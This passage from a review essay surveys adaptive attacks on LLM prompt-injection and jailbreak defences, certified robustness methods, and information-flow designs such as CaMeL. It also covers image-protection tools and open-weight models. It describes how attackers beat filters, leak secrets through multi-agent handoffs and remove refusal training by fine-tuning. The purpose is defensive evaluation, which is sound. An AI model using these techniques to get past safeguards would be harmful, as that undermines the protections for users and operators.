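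Surviving an automated attack is therefore weaker evidence of robustness for a language model than for an image classifier. Rando and colleagues mention the more optimistic view that jailbreaks are a simpler problem, because the defender only has to prevent certain behaviour, whatever the context. This might make a good defence easier to build, but a developer would still have trouble showing that it worked.

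### The gap in other studies

Earlier in 2025, Zhan, Fang and colleagues broke eight defences for agents in *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*, succeeding more than half the time against each. They added an optimised string to a hidden instruction. These attacks often worked better against a defended agent than a plain instruction did against an undefended one, so part of the increase in success came from optimisation in general. To separate this from the benefit of knowing the defence, they also tested two of the defences against strings optimised on an undefended agent.

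| Defence | Agent's model | String optimised without the defence | String optimised against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejecting improbable text | Vicuna-7B | 24% | 76% |
| Rejecting improbable text | Llama 3 8B | 22% | 61% |
| Paraphrasing what the agent reads | Vicuna-7B | 53% | 79% |
| Paraphrasing what the agent reads | Llama 3 8B | 8% | 54% |

Adapting to the defence added at least 26 percentage points in all four cases. The attackers had full access to both models, which are small by current standards, and they attacked each defence separately.

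He, Wang and colleagues (2026) found similar gaps in *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*, which compares the best static attack with the best adaptive attack on each of several defences. On one small model, the average success rate was 21.7% for the static attacks and 41.8% for the adaptive ones. Across two models, the average increase was 15.8 percentage points. But they ran the static attacks on 420 cases and the adaptive ones on 40 cases from a subset they call vulnerable, so some of the increase may come from using cases that were easier to attack.

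Another defence, JBShield, checks a model's internal activity for signs of a harmful request and of a jailbreak. The reported success rate of attacks against it was 0% in some settings. Derya and Sunar (2026), in *Revisiting JBShield*, raised this to as much as 53.4% with an attack that kept one of the two signals below its threshold.

A natural response is to train the model on adaptive attacks, as Madry and colleagues did for images. When He and colleagues tried this, their automated attacker kept reusing two templates that worked. The trained model resisted those, but the success rate of a kind of attack it hadn't seen rose from 25.7% to 30.7%.

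### Attackers who keep trying

Short tests can miss attacks that take time to find. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026) put three secrets in a chatbot's instructions and had an AI attacker try to extract them, with ten attempts per round. They scored leaks from 0 to 1, with 0.9 for a reply that revealed all three secrets. In the first 25 rounds, no reply scored above 0.7 against any defence. The attacker then carried on for up to 500 rounds. It reached 0.9 in round 39 against a set of input filters, and in round 277 against security rules placed at both ends of the instructions. Scores usually stayed near zero for a long time and then jumped in a single round.

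Jain, Hartmann and Li, in *Adaptive Adversaries*, tested language models in 21 scenarios against attackers who could see earlier replies. The attackers' success rates were 0–1% on the first turn and 8.3–19.0% over 15 rounds. Some of this increase would have occurred without adaptation, since an attacker with a 1% chance on each of 15 independent attempts would succeed at least once 14% of the time. A better test of adaptation would compare these attackers with others who also had 15 attempts but never saw a reply.

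Repeated attempts don't always raise the success rate that quickly. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's results for Claude Opus 4.5 as a coding agent. An adaptive attacker succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. If each attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of success, the rates would have been about 38% with ten and over 99% with a hundred. Some cases are evidently much harder than others, and a developer can't work out how many are hard from the single-attempt rate alone.

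### Filters in layers

Developers often use several filters in the hope that one will catch what another misses. Suppose that on some set of inputs, a share p₁ of attacks gets past the first filter and p₂ gets past the second. With ρ for the correlation between their failures, the share that gets past both is:

**p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))**

If two filters each miss 10% of attacks and their failures are independent, 1% of attacks get past both. If the correlation between their failures is 0.5, 5.5% do. An attacker who can test the complete system will also look for inputs that both filters miss, which neither calculation accounts for.

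*How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) tested seven layers of defence on two older, small models. On the main model, an attack that combined and varied fixed sentences succeeded 74% of the time without defences. One layer, a classifier that checks prompts and responses, cut this to 3%. Five of the others made no measurable difference. A second attack, in which a language model rewrote its own prompts, got past the same classifier 19% of the time with a thirtieth of the search budget.

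They also used the results for individual layers to predict how the full stack would perform. Wherever the measurements were precise enough to tell, more attacks got through than predicted. The stack also refused 83% of harmless test prompts, compared with a predicted 60%.

Combining defences can still help. Deep and colleagues combined all their defences except a filter on the chatbot's replies. Of 5,000 attacks, 23 caused a leak, and the worst leak scored only 0.1, too low to include a secret. Each of the defences that relied on the model had failed almost completely when used alone. However, Nasr and colleagues report that their attacks still worked against several filters combined.

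### Defences that held

The filter on replies was the only single defence that Deep and colleagues didn't break. It is ordinary application code that blocks any reply containing text from the chatbot's instructions. They detected no leaks in three campaigns of 500 rounds, or 15,000 attacks. No prompt can change the filter's rule, and the filter only has to check for a short list of secrets.

However, their scoring program looked for almost the same text as the filter, so it could hardly have found a leak that the filter missed. A reworded or encoded secret could pass the filter and go uncounted, as Deep and colleagues acknowledge. Rando and colleagues had warned that a defence will look nearly perfect if it resembles the judge that scores it. The result supports only the narrower claim that the filter stops exact copies of the secrets. Developers can avoid the problem by keeping passwords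 out of the instructions, which Deep and colleagues also recommend. Their company, Swept AI, sells security testing, and the paper promotes its tools.

Two research teams proposed defences that held up in the teams' own adaptive tests. He and colleagues trained a model on varied attacks to check whether each action followed from the user's request. Each of six adaptive attacks succeeded less than 10% of the time, though with 40 cases, one success changes the rate by 2.5 percentage points. Derya and Sunar built a replacement for JBShield that compares signals from several layers of the model. An attacker with full knowledge of it succeeded 7% of the time and needed 13 times as much computation. The record of image defences suggests waiting for outside teams to attack these two before relying on them.

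Progent runs outside the model and enforces rules about the agent's actions. In independent testing on a small model, Narisetty and colleagues found that a static attack succeeded 4.2% of the time and a handmade adaptive attack 2.6%.

### Attacks devised by AI agents

Until recently, attacking an unusual defence required an expert to study it and write code. AI agents can now do some of this work. The AutoAdvExBench benchmark tests whether agents can break 75 defences against adversarial examples without help. According to *Claudini* (2026), the best agents succeeded on 21% of the real research defences and 75% of those written as exercises.

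The agents in *Claudini* started with more than 30 published attack algorithms, then wrote, tested and revised their own. Their best algorithm got past a safety filter from OpenAI on 80% of test requests, compared with 48% for the best existing method. Another, which the agents had developed on unrelated models, succeeded 100% of the time against a version of MetaSecAlign, compared with 82% for earlier automated methods. In that test, the attack only had to make the model output a particular word, which is easier than making an agent take a harmful action.

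Most of the improvement came from combining and tuning known methods, and the agents did much worse without the library. Even so, they make moving second easier. An attacker who couldn't design an adaptive attack may be able to have an agent design one, so developers can rely less on their system being too obscure to attract an expert.

Developers can use the same agents before release, and *Claudini* argues that this should be the minimum standard for testing a defence. But a defence that doesn't change will later face attackers with better agents than its developer used. Anyone reporting such a test should therefore state which agents ran the attack and when.

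### How realistic is the attacker?

Real attackers have limited budgets and may get little feedback, so one can object that these studies exaggerate the danger. Nasr and colleagues reply that they wanted to know whether the defences work, not what resources it takes to break them, and that a defence that fails after a day on a GPU cluster isn't secure in the way that good encryption is. This reply is convincing for defences whose designers reported almost no successful attacks, but it is less useful to a developer who wants to know how many attacks to expect.

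The attacks didn't always need large resources. When the search attack succeeded, it took a median of 13 to 110 queries, depending on the model and defence. The contestants had no access to the models' parameters or the filters' scores.

Ma and colleagues tested the objection more directly. Their attacker doesn't know the defence, learns only how often each attack succeeds, and stops after six rounds. On GPT-4o-mini, it raised the success rate against PIGuard from 0% to 28.0%, and against another filter, DataFilter, from 12.6% to 33.4%. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, it reached only 4.6% against PIGuard. Both PIGuard rates are well below the 71% that Nasr and colleagues achieved with more queries and feedback, though on a different model. The objection is therefore partly right about how often attacks succeed, but even this weak attacker showed that the static result was too optimistic.

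Whether an attacker can get this feedback depends on the product. Anyone can test a public chatbot, and someone planning a prompt injection can often practise on their own account with the same service. A company's private agent is harder to practise on, because outsiders may learn only whether an attack worked.

The attacker's success rate also depends on what the user asks for. On GPT-4o-mini, the weak attacker beat PIGuard 17.3% of the time when the user specified the whole task, and 54.2% of the time when the user told the agent to do whatever a document said. In the second case, the agent is supposed to follow instructions in the document, so an attacker's instruction can look like part of the task.

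## Certificates and guarantees by design

Even a careful test can miss the best attack. A certificate is a proof that no attack within a stated set, including those nobody has thought of, can change a model's output on a given input. In the minimax inequality, this means that the largest S over the set is 0 for a defence the developer has already chosen. An attacker who knows everything about the defence and moves last therefore gains nothing, unless the attack lies outside the set or the proof doesn't match the running program.

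### Noise and voting

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter showed in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) how to get certificates from almost any image classifier with randomised smoothing, which takes a majority vote of the classifier's labels for noisy copies of a picture. The noise on each colour value follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ. They also trained the classifier on noisy pictures, because a network trained only on clean ones may mislabel noisy ones.

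A small change to the picture can't alter the vote much, because the noisy copies of the original and of the altered picture largely overlap. Let p_A be the probability that a noisy copy gets the most common label, and p_B the probability that it gets the runner-up. The winning label stays the same for every change smaller than:

**R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))**

Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. For example, 90% of the curve lies below 1.28, so Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28. The radius R is a Euclidean distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the colour values, each of which runs from 0 to 1.

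Suppose σ is 0.5, p_A is 0.9 and p_B is 0.1. Then R = 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28), or about 0.64. A CIFAR-10 photograph has 3,072 colour values, each with 256 possible levels. Changing one value by 163 levels, or every value by about 3, moves the photograph a distance of about 0.64. The usual test on CIFAR-10 lets the attacker change every value by 8 levels, a distance of about 1.74, so this certificate wouldn't cover all the changes the test allows.

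The proof considers the worst classifier that would produce the same votes. Suppose the attacker moves the picture a distance d in some direction. The worst classifier gives the winning label to everything except the 10% of the original noisy copies that lie furthest in that direction, because the altered picture's copies are most concentrated there. After the move, the winning label's share of the vote is:

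**Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − d/σ)**

If d is 0.5, the share falls from 0.9 to Φ(0.28), or about 0.61, so the label still has a majority. The share reaches one half when d is about 0.64. Any other classifier with the same p_A keeps at least this share, so the proof doesn't depend on how the network works. Cohen and colleagues also proved that nobody can certify a larger radius from these two probabilities alone.

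### Confidence and abstention

Nobody can calculate p_A exactly for a large network. Cohen and colleagues guessed the winning label from 100 noisy copies, then used 100,000 more to find a lower bound on p_A with 99.9% confidence. They took p_B to be 1 minus that bound, the largest it could be. If 90,000 of the copies get the winning label, the bound is about 0.897 and the certified radius shrinks from 0.64 to 0.63. If the bound is one half or less, the procedure abstains.

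The number of copies also limits the radius. Even if all 100,000 copies get the same label, the true probability could be slightly below 1, so the largest radius that can be certified at σ = 0.5 is about 1.9. With 100 copies it is about 0.75. In 2019, certifying one CIFAR-10 photograph took 15 seconds, and certifying a larger ImageNet photograph took 110 seconds. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports a nearly tenfold speed-up from replacing much of the sampling with calculation.

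A service that only needs a label can use far fewer copies and abstain when the vote is close. The ImageNet classifier abstained on 12% of ordinary pictures with 100 copies and on 1% with 10,000. An attacker who stays within the certified radius can't make another label win, but can bring the vote so close to a tie that the service usually abstains. Abstaining is a nuisance in a photo-sorting program, but it may be a serious problem in a car that needs to identify a road sign.

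### Exact verification and bound propagation

Other methods produce certificates without random sampling. Exact verification translates the network and the permitted changes into constraints, then searches for a permitted change that alters the label. If the search finishes, it either finds an adversarial example or proves that none exists. Cohen and colleagues reported that no exact method had worked on networks with more than about 100,000 internal values. Six years later, *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) still described most formal verification as limited to models much smaller than those in use.

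Bound propagation is faster but may fail to certify a label that is safe. It starts with the range of values each input can take and calculates the range of possible results after each layer. Suppose a network copies an input x into two internal values, subtracts one from the other and adds 0.5, then labels the picture a cat if the result is positive. The result is always 0.5, so no attack could change the label. But if x can be anything from −1 to 1, a method that tracks only the separate ranges calculates a result between −1.5 and 2.5, because the ranges don't record that the two values are equal. The method therefore can't certify the label. More elaborate versions track some of these relationships but need more computation.

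A third approach limits how quickly the network's output can change. If the output f(x) changes by at most K for each unit of distance between inputs, and its sign determines the label, no change to the input smaller than |f(x)|/K can alter the label. Multiplying the limits for the separate layers gives a value for K, but usually one so large that the certificate is useless. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) avoids this by building the network from layers that never increase distances, so K is 1. Its certificates need no noisy copies of the input and have no sampling error.

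### Certified accuracy and accuracy under attack

Certified accuracy is the share of test pictures that a model labels correctly and with a certificate of at least a given radius. The table compares it with ordinary accuracy.

| Pictures and method | Radius | Accuracy without attack | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, LipNeXt | 0.14 | 92.7% | 81.7% |
| CIFAR-10, LipNeXt | 0.42 | 92.7% | 55.8% |
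| ImageNet, LipNeXt | 0.14 | 57.0% | 41.2% |
| ImageNet, LipNeXt | 1.0 | 41.0% | 22.4% |
| ImageNet, smoothing in 2019 | 1.0 | 57% | 37% |

At a radius of 1.0 on ImageNet, smoothing had higher certified accuracy in 2019 than LipNeXt does now, though Cohen and colleagues measured it on only 500 images and each of their certificates has up to a 0.1% chance of being wrong. Removing that chance evidently lowers certified accuracy.

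On CIFAR-10, a radius of 0.42 is enough to change every colour value by about 2 levels. The best models trained on attacks score a little over 70% when every value can change by up to 8 levels. The comparison isn't exact, because the two limits measure changes differently, but certificates cover much smaller changes than developers test against.

Certified accuracy is a lower limit on a model's accuracy against the best attack in the set, while accuracy under any particular attack is an upper limit, so a gap between the two doesn't mean that certified models are weaker. *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) reports both for the same models. Robustness under attack was above the certified figure in every test, by up to 30 percentage points. Some of that gap is an artefact, because the attacks came from a different model and a better attacker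 would have narrowed it. The robustness figure also left out inputs that the detector got wrong without any attack.

### Attacks outside and around the certificate

An attacker can make a larger change than the certificate covers. In 2020 Amin Ghiasi, Ali Shafahi and Tom Goldstein showed that the altered picture can also receive a certificate. Their Shadow Attack changes colours smoothly across a picture, as a shadow or a tint would. The total change looks natural but is far larger than the certified radius. They chose changes that made the classifier confident in a wrong label, so the altered picture received a certificate for that label, often with a radius as large as a genuine picture's.

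The proof is still correct in these cases. It guarantees that every picture close to the altered one gets the same label, and they all do, but that label is wrong. The attack works against people who treat a large radius as a sign that a picture is genuine.

Jiankai Jin, Olga Ohrimenko and Benjamin Rubinstein (2022) exploited rounding errors to attack certified classifiers. Certificates assume exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers. The researchers searched for changes just inside the certified radius where rounding errors let the label change. They succeeded more than half the time on randomly generated linear classifiers, which have a simple exact formula for the radius, and less often on neural networks. Developers can prevent this by rounding every calculation in the cautious direction, which makes the radius slightly smaller. An attacker gains little from these changes, since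 the certificate doesn't cover slightly larger ones anyway. But a developer who claims a proof about a running program has to account for the rounding.

### One input and a deployed system

Researchers calculate certified accuracy on unaltered test pictures whose correct labels they know. A deployed system receives a picture that somebody may already have altered. The certificate for that picture shows that the system gives the same label to every picture within distance R of it. If the original picture is within that distance, the attacker hasn't changed the label. But the developer doesn't know whether the original is that close, or whether the system would have labeled it correctly.

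A certified accuracy of 55.8% also applies only to pictures like those in the test. If a camera produces darker or blurrier pictures, the share with certificates may be much lower. Software also often crops or resizes a picture before the classifier receives it, and a limit on changes to the processed version isn't the same as a limit on changes to the original.

Sampling errors also add up. A service that issued a million smoothing certificates a day, each at 99.9% confidence, could issue up to 1,000 false ones a day on average.

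### Erasing words from a prompt

Text has no obvious equivalent of a small change in pixel brightness, so a developer has to define the certified set differently. *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Aounon Kumar and colleagues, 2023) proposes one approach, erase-and-check, for attackers who add a string of tokens to the end of a harmful request, such as the 20-token strings that GCG finds. The method gives a safety filter the full prompt, then the prompt without its last token, then without its last two, and so on up to a limit. If the filter flags any version, erase-and-check rejects the prompt.

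Suppose the filter flags a harmful request on its own. Whatever ending of up to 20 tokens an attacker adds, one of the shortened versions is the original request, so the filter flags that version. A developer can therefore test the filter on plain harmful requests, and every success also holds against all possible endings of up to 20 tokens. With the language model Llama 2 as the filter, this certified more than 90% of the harmful test prompts.

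The cost rises quickly if the attacker can put the extra tokens elsewhere. For a prompt of 100 tokens, the filter has to check:

| Where the attacker can add up to 20 tokens | Versions to check |
|---|---|
| At the end | 21 |
| In one block anywhere | 1,811 |
| Scattered anywhere | More than 10²⁰ |

Extra checks also cause more false alarms. If the filter wrongly flagged 1% of harmless texts and its mistakes were independent, 21 checks would reject 19% of harmless prompts. The real figure should be lower, because versions that differ by one token usually get the same answer.

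More seriously, the proof covers only additions to a request that the filter already recognises as harmful. The certificate doesn't apply when an attacker rewrites the request as fiction or puts it into cipher, because this changes the original wording instead of adding to it. Erase-and-check is a sound defence against one family of attacks, but an attacker who moves last can choose a different kind.

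### Limiting what an agent can do

Developers of agents can avoid having to list dangerous texts by guaranteeing something about the agent's actions instead. Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues took this approach in 2025 with CaMeL, which builds on the programmer Simon Willison's idea of using two language models. The planning model reads the user's request and writes a program to carry it out, but never receives emails, web pages or other untrusted content. The quarantined model reads that content but has no tools.

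An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains that the interpreter tags each value with where it came from and who may read it. Before each tool call, a policy checks the tags and allows or denies the call. These rules, called information-flow controls, restrict where data may go based on its origin rather than its wording.

Suppose a user asks an agent to email a budget file to Priya, whose address is in some meeting notes. An attacker has edited the notes, replacing Priya's address with another and adding an instruction to forward the user's whole inbox.

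1. The planning model reads the request and writes a program that opens the notes, extracts Priya's address, opens the budget file and emails it to that address.
2. The interpreter opens the notes and tags their contents as untrusted. The planning model doesn't see them.
3. The quarantined model reads the notes to find the address. Even if the hidden instruction fools it, it can't send anything, and the program has no step that forwards the inbox.
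4. The quarantined model returns the attacker's address. The interpreter tags it as coming from the notes, and tags the budget file with the people allowed to read it.
5. The program tries to email the file. The policy finds that the recipient isn't one of the permitted readers, so the interpreter refuses.

Fixing the program in advance is enough to stop the instruction about the inbox but not the false address, because the program emails the file to whatever address it finds. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) gives an altered recipient address as an example of what the tags and policies are for.

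The wording of the injection makes no difference to the last step, so the attacker gains nothing by trying thousands of versions. But the guarantee depends on correct tags and policies. If the policy let anyone receive the budget file, or the user pasted the attacker's text into the request, the email would be sent. The guarantee also doesn't cover what the agent tells the user. False notes can still produce a false summary, which is explicitly outside CaMeL's scope.

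### The cost in completed tasks

Narisetty and colleagues cite results from CaMeL's designers in which an agent using OpenAI's o3 completed 77% of AgentDojo tasks with CaMeL and 84% without it. The agent used nearly three times as many tokens with the defence. Later studies found larger losses.

*The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) tests CaMeL with its policies on and off, using AgentDojo's banking tasks. With GPT-5.2, the agent completed 67% of tasks without the policies and 37.5% with them. No attack succeeded with the policies on, though not all the runs finished. A few attacks succeeded without the policies, but in two thirds of the combinations of task and attack, the attacker needed a tool that the planned program wouldn't use, so separating the two models was usually enough to stop the attack.

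*AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) presents 60 tasks in which the agent must change its plan after reading something, for example when a checkout page requires it to log in first. CaMeL stopped every attack but completed no tasks with any of the four models reported, while GPT-4o without a defence completed 53%. Only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks need this kind of replanning, which helps explain why CaMeL had seemed to reduce task completion so much less there. The researchers also told the agents not to ask the user for confirmation, so the test left out one way a real product might recover.

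CaMeL may reduce task completion less when the models are better. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, tested teams of agents on industrial maintenance tasks. CaMeL lowered the completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Stronger models are presumably better at writing a program that works without seeing the data first. That skill wouldn't help with tasks where nobody could know the right steps in advance.

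### Adaptive tests in 2026

The adaptive attacker that Ma and colleagues built was much less successful against designs that restrict actions than against filters. CaMeL was the most effective of the ten defences they tested, but it also reduced task completion the most on four of five models. ROPE, another design that tracks where data comes from, was also effective and reduced task completion by at most 7 percentage points.

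DRIFT did worse. It restricts the agent to a plan but also has a language model judge whether new instructions conflict with the user's task. Adapting the attack raised its success rate from 2.6% to 6.4% on GPT-4o-mini and from 3.9% to 9.0% on Gemini 2.5 Flash. These rates are still low, but they suggest that an attacker can make progress wherever the outcome depends on a model's judgement.

Shkolnikov (2026), in *Composable Trust for Language Models*, shows the same division within one system. Fixed code decides which actions the system may take, using only trusted inputs, and a proof shows that this limit holds for every possible untrusted text. Prompts are meant to keep injected commands from affecting the written answer, but this defense has no proof. The prompt defense resisted 94% of attacks in an ordinary test and 87% in an adaptive one, while the limit on actions held throughout.

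None of this amounts to the kind of attack that Nasr and colleagues mounted on other defences. Ma and colleagues used a much weaker attacker, and Narisetty and colleagues point out that designers have tested most action-restricting systems mainly on fixed attacks. A well-informed attacker would probably target mistakes in CaMeL's policies and gaps in what its interpreter tracks, rather than reword injections.

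### Gaps in the tracking

Researchers have found several such gaps. Garby and colleagues describe one, in which a program could reveal whether a bank balance is high. The program sets a marker to "rich", changes it if the balance is low, and sends an email if the marker is still "rich". CaMeL tags the marker as secret only if the program changes it. When the balance is high, the program skips that step, so the marker stays public and the email goes out. An attacker can't write this program, because the planning model never reads the attacker's text, but the planning model could write something similar by accident.

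They also found that whether a policy blocks an action can reveal one bit of a secret. CaMeL reruns failed programs in a loop that the interpreter doesn't track, so repeated attempts could reveal the whole secret bit by bit. A computer-checked proof shows that their own system has no such leaks, apart from what an outsider can learn from whether a program finishes. The system completed about twice as many banking tasks as CaMeL did with its policies on, partly because the system's programs can explicitly mark an untrusted value as trusted.

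Because of that permission, two of 1,296 attacks on the system succeeded, both on a task where the user asked the agent to pay a bill by following the instructions in a file. The attacker had replaced the file with a different payment request. No rule based on where data comes from can distinguish the right bill from the wrong one if both come from the same file and the user has said to trust it.

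The guarantee can also fail when agents work together. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a team of three agents, each protected by CaMeL, and asked it to send a summary of job applicants to a colleague on Slack. One agent read the applicants' records, which contained an instruction to email the data to an outside address. The coordinating agent never acted on this text, but it pasted the summary into its request to the messaging agent. That agent treated the whole request as coming from its user and emailed the data to the attacker.

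The researchers proved that under mild assumptions, any such team that reads untrusted data has this weakness. Their defense sends instructions and data separately, and the interpreter blocks any instruction that contains data from a tool. On their version of AgentDojo for teams, fixed attacks succeeded an average of 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% when CaMeL protected each agent separately, and never with the new defense. All the attacks that succeeded against separately protected agents used the gap between agents.

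### Are the guarantees too narrow to matter?

Critics can reasonably object that certificates for images cover only tiny changes. Real attackers rarely have to keep their changes that small, as Gilmer and colleagues argued, and even one who wants a picture to look natural can make larger changes with the Shadow Attack. Certified models are also less accurate on unaltered images. If the main danger lies outside the certified set, a developer would do better to work on other defenses.

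The case for certificates is that every other claim about robustness depends on a guess about the attacker's skill, and designers have often guessed wrong, as the history of broken defences shows. A certificate replaces that guess with an explicit assumption about what the attacker can change. The assumption may be unrealistic, but anyone can compare it with the actual system. Certificates also help researchers check their attacks, since an attack that appears to succeed inside a certified set points to a mistake in the attack, the proof or the code.

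The criticism is much weaker for designs like CaMeL. Their guarantees cover any text an attacker might hide in an email or web page, which is what real attackers can control. However, the guarantees only limit actions and leave the content of answers unprotected. That is a good tradeoff for an agent that pays bills or sends files, where wrong actions cause most of the harm. It doesn't help a developer who wants to stop a chatbot from explaining how to build a weapon, because in that case the text itself is the harmful output.

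## Defences that cannot be changed after release

A developer can restrict an agent's actions only while it controls the software around the model. Some defenders lose all control when they publish. Someone who posts a photograph can't recall the copies, and a company that lets people download a model can't alter the copies already downloaded. An attacker can keep a copy and wait for methods that didn't exist when it was published.

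### Photographs altered against face recognition

Companies train face-recognition systems on photographs collected from the web and offer the systems to police forces and private customers. People can use two public tools, Fawkes (released in July 2020) and LowKey (January 2021), to alter their photographs slightly before posting them. A system trained on the altered photographs should fail to recognise the person in an unaltered one, such as a frame from a security camera. By April 2021 people had downloaded Fawkes 500,000 times.

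*Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition* (Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues, 2021) tested both tools. Research on data poisoning, as this kind of interference is called, treats whoever alters the data as the attacker and whoever trains the model as the defender. In ordinary terms the roles are reversed, because the person in the photograph is protecting their privacy. This section therefore calls the two sides the user, who defends and moves first, and the trainer, who attacks and moves last.

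A typical face recognition system uses a neural network to turn each picture into a list of numbers. It then labels a new picture with the name attached to the most similar list in its collection. Fawkes and LowKey turn the user's pictures into adversarial examples, so that the network produces misleading lists for them. The user doesn't know which network the trainer has, so the tools choose changes that fool a few known networks and rely on those changes fooling the trainer's network too.

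The researchers used more than 50,000 pictures of 530 celebrities. In each test, one celebrity played the user, and the researchers altered every picture of that person in the trainer's collection. They counted how often the system gave the wrong name to unaltered pictures of the same person, and averaged the results over 20 people. The tools worked against a network called WebFace, where the error rate was 55–77% for people who used them and 8% for people who didn't.

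### Training against the tool, or waiting

A tool meant for the public is also available to whoever trains the face recognition model. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues ran Fawkes and LowKey on pictures of 265 other people and trained WebFace on both the original and the altered versions. The model's error rate on the tools' users then fell to its rate for the average person. Training against these tools is easier than adversarial training because the published photographs stay the same after the model changes.

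The trainer can also look for altered pictures and discard them. A detector caught 99.8% of the altered pictures, and 99.8% of the pictures it flagged were altered. Detection could itself harm users if the police wanted to know who was hiding. A tool might resist both methods by making secret random choices for each user, but designing one was an open problem, and it wouldn't stop a trainer who waits.

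A trainer who waits for better networks doesn't need to know that the tools exist. The original Fawkes substantially raised the error rate only on WebFace, the network its designers had targeted. An update in April 2021 raised the error rate to 100% on the newer network it targeted and worked on several others. It failed against MagFace, which had come out a month earlier, so a trainer who already had MagFace didn't have to wait. LowKey fooled MagFace, but it only raised the error rate for its users from about 8% to 16% on a network built from CLIP, an image model that OpenAI released in the same month as LowKey.

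The researchers also altered photographs to fool four ordinary image-classification networks available in 2015, then tested later networks on the same photographs.

| Network | Year | Accuracy on originals | Accuracy on altered pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | 2015 | 76% | 8% |
| Dual Path Network | 2017 | 80% | 25% |
| WSL-ResNeXt | 2018 | 85% | 49% |
| ResNeSt-101 | 2020 | 79% | 38% |
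| ViT-16 | 2020 | 83% | 57% |

Nobody had trained the later networks to resist these pictures. The old attack still lowered the best network's accuracy by 26 percentage points, so Radiya-Dixit and colleagues seem to overstate the case when they describe it as almost ineffective by the end. But a trainer can keep trying new networks and needs only one that works well on them.

### Why the tools can't catch up

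Spammers and filter makers can keep adapting to each other because every message is new, but a user cannot change photographs that a facial recognition trainer has already saved. Suppose that a user posts pictures altered to prevent recognition every year from 2021 to 2024, with a better tool each time, and in 2025 the trainer finds a network that resists the 2021 tool. The trainer can then use only the 2021 pictures, because faces change slowly enough that a system trained on pictures of somebody at 20 can still recognise them at 30. Each year's tool therefore has to defeat every network that appears for a decade or more, while the trainer needs only one network that defeats one year's tool.

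Radiya-Dixit and colleagues conclude that no arms race is possible. In one experiment, they altered half of a user's pictures with the original Fawkes and half with its update. The network's error rate was 6%, compared with 100% when they used the update alone. Posting a single unaltered picture also greatly weakened the protection. Most people already have such pictures online, and a trainer could avoid altered ones by using only pictures posted before the first tools appeared. Users can't check how well they are protected, because the trainer's system is secret.

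The argument assumes that the trainer has kept the old pictures and knows whose they are. The experiments also used tidy collections with one user at a time, which probably made the trainer's task easier. The argument is still hard to dismiss for anyone who wants lasting privacy, and the researchers recommend laws against intrusive face recognition instead. A tool that works for a year might still help someone who only needs to avoid recognition for that year. The order of moves also changes if people alter their appearance in front of the camera, for example with make-up, because the recognition system is already in place and the person hiding from it moves last.

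### Tools that protect artists

A forger can train an image generator on a few of an artist's pictures and produce new ones in the same style. The tools Glaze and Mist alter pictures before publication to disrupt this training. *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI* (Hönig, Rando et al., 2024) tested both tools and Anti-DreamBooth, which is designed to prevent fake pictures of people.

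The researchers imitated ten artists, using 18 protected pictures for each, and asked online workers to compare the results with imitations made from unprotected art. If the protection had no effect, the workers would choose each kind about half the time. After the researchers cleaned the protected pictures with ordinary image-processing tools, the workers preferred the resulting imitations more than 40% of the time for the median artist, whichever protection was used. With Glaze, the workers preferred the imitations made from protected pictures 30% of the time even when the researchers hadn't tried to remove the protection. Artists might have judged more strictly, but most of those the researchers approached didn't want to take part.

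These attacks used only methods that existed when the protections came out, so forgers could have used them immediately. New versions of Glaze and Mist released after the study failed against the same attacks. Glaze 2.1 then targeted those attacks specifically, but it could not protect art that people had already downloaded.

Waiting for newer image models has since made the forger's work easier. *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need* (Pleimling, Abdullah and colleagues, 2026) tested general-purpose image models against six protections, including watermarks and UnGANable, a tool against deepfakes. The attack weakened all six without being adjusted for any of them, and newer models were generally better at it. One recovered a usable face from 78% of the pictures protected by UnGANable, compared with 64% for an older model. Even after the best of these general-purpose attacks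 on one watermark, a detector could still find it in 68% of the pictures.

The researchers also redesigned two protections with the attack in mind. On 17 pictures that the attack had previously beaten, the redesigned UnGANable protected only 17%. The other, a hidden mark for tracing misused pictures, became undetectable after the attack. A defender who anticipates one image model still has to guess which one the forger will use. *Purify Once, Edit Freely* (2026) makes this point about tools against unwanted editing, which designers tune to a particular model.

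### Models that anyone can download

An open-weight model is one whose developer publishes its weights, the numbers it learned in training. Anyone can then run it on their own computer, and the developer can't patch it, monitor its use or ban users. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) points out that filters on requests and replies don't help either, because whoever runs the model can leave them out.

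Any lasting protection therefore has to be in the weights, which the attacker can change. Attackers usually do this by fine-tuning, which means training the model further on a small set of examples. Developers normally train models to refuse harmful requests, but a few steps of fine-tuning (each step is one adjustment of the weights) can undo that training.

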